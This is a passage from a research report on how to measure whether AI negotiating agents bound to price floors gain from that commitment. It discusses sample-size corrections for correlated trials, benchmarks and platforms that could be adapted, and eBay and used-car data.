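If the same AI buyer negotiates 194 times, the results are not independent, because its copies share their training and instructions and tend to make the same mistakes. In an auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), one model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials, while another did so in only 3.3% of trials. Running more trials with one of these models would reveal little about the other.

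A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of negotiations run with each combination of model and instructions, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 negotiations per combination and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the test needs about 563 negotiations instead of 194. With the same correlation, 10,000 negotiations by a single model provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding models from different companies, instructions from different people and different goods is better than rerunning one setup.

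People who learn from each other aren't independent either. Heggedal and colleagues kept students in separate groups of eight and treated each group's average as one observation. The 192 students in their main comparison therefore provided 24 observations.

### Benchmarks that researchers could adapt

Researchers could build some of this from existing tools. In the 15,000-negotiation benchmark from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, agents use separate commands to make offers and send messages. A researcher could make the offer command reject any price below $9,800 without changing the agent's instructions. Albayaydh and Zhao's software, which checks agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before delivering them, could enforce the same limit and attach proof of it.

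Qian and colleagues ran their chip-trading game on Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform, and gave AI agents the same starting positions that groups of people had faced. Researchers could use the same approach to compare human and AI buyers directly. They could also add binding demands as another condition in the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu designed.

Anthropic could repeat Project Deal, its office market, with enforced price floors in some of the parallel markets. The new experiment would need far more people than the original 69, because one person's sales aren't independent of each other.

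The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse hasty commitments, first in conversations, then in negotiations where agents delegate to other agents, and later in more complex environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. These tests would show how readily models bind themselves or advise others to do so. To learn whether the other side yields to a commitment, researchers would also need to vary what that side can see.

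### Traces in company data

An agent bound to a price makes the same offer whatever the other side proposes, but so does an agent whose owner has chosen a fixed-price policy or one that has already reached its true limit. Records of secret limits can rule out the last explanation. The used-car auction data that Larsen studied are public and include each seller's secret reserve price and every offer, according to IACM's *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research*. Researchers can use the data to look for sellers who refused offers well above their reserve, though a reserve price may not be the seller's true minimum.

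A bound agent also lets profitable deals fail, but a seller may turn down $9,000 simply because she expects a better buyer tomorrow, and many ordinary negotiations fail. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of more than 25 million eBay listings, only a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the others ended in delay or no deal. Failed deals are stronger evidence of commitment if the failures continue when the seller has no other buyers and the goods are losing value.

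The most telling evidence would be a gain that disappears when the seller hides the commitment. Even then, commitment might not be the cause, because buyers may just take a visible sign of firmness to mean that the seller is patient. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* found that eBay items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 5–8% lower than items at nearby precise prices, but the offers came 6–11 days sooner. Sellers who set precise prices seem to be less hurried, though they are still free to concede.

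The researchers also looked at goods listed in pounds. eBay converted these prices to dollars for American buyers, so a round price in pounds no longer looked round. According to PBS, goods with non-round dollar prices still sold for more, though the effect was weaker. Hiding a signal can therefore change prices even when no one has made a binding commitment.

Public data can't settle whether strategic commitment works for AI agents in real negotiations. Neither the used-car records nor those in NBER's *eBay Best Offer Bargaining Data*, which eBay approved for release, show whether a seller had given up the ability to concede. The companies that run selling agents and marketplaces are more likely to have logs that would show each agent's limit, who could change it and what buyers saw. A company could run the four-group experiment on its own customers, but an outside researcher would need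 its permission to check the results.

### What would count against the concern

To show that AI agents gain little from strategic commitment, researchers should decide beforehand how small a gain would be harmless, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't be enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real gain. Godazgar and colleagues used this method to test whether describing an AI as a person's delegate changed the penalty for being labelled AI. They estimated almost no change, but their margin of error extended just past the limit they had set, so they couldn't rule out a meaningful effect.

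For the car seller, a reasonable goal might be to rule out a gain of $50 or more per negotiation. If ordinary bargaining earns $1,000 and commitment truly adds nothing, this would take about 2,000 independent negotiations, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. That is ten times as many as it takes to detect a yield rate of 60%.

The concern would be much weaker if large experiments with people, agents and advised people all ruled out such a gain, or if the gain disappeared once buyers could return or go elsewhere. If bound agents earned just as much when buyers couldn't verify that they were bound, the extra money would come from stubbornness, and refusing to certify price floors wouldn't protect anyone. If sellers gained but buyers lost nothing, as in Jena, commitment would be preventing failed deals, so there would be little reason to restrict it.
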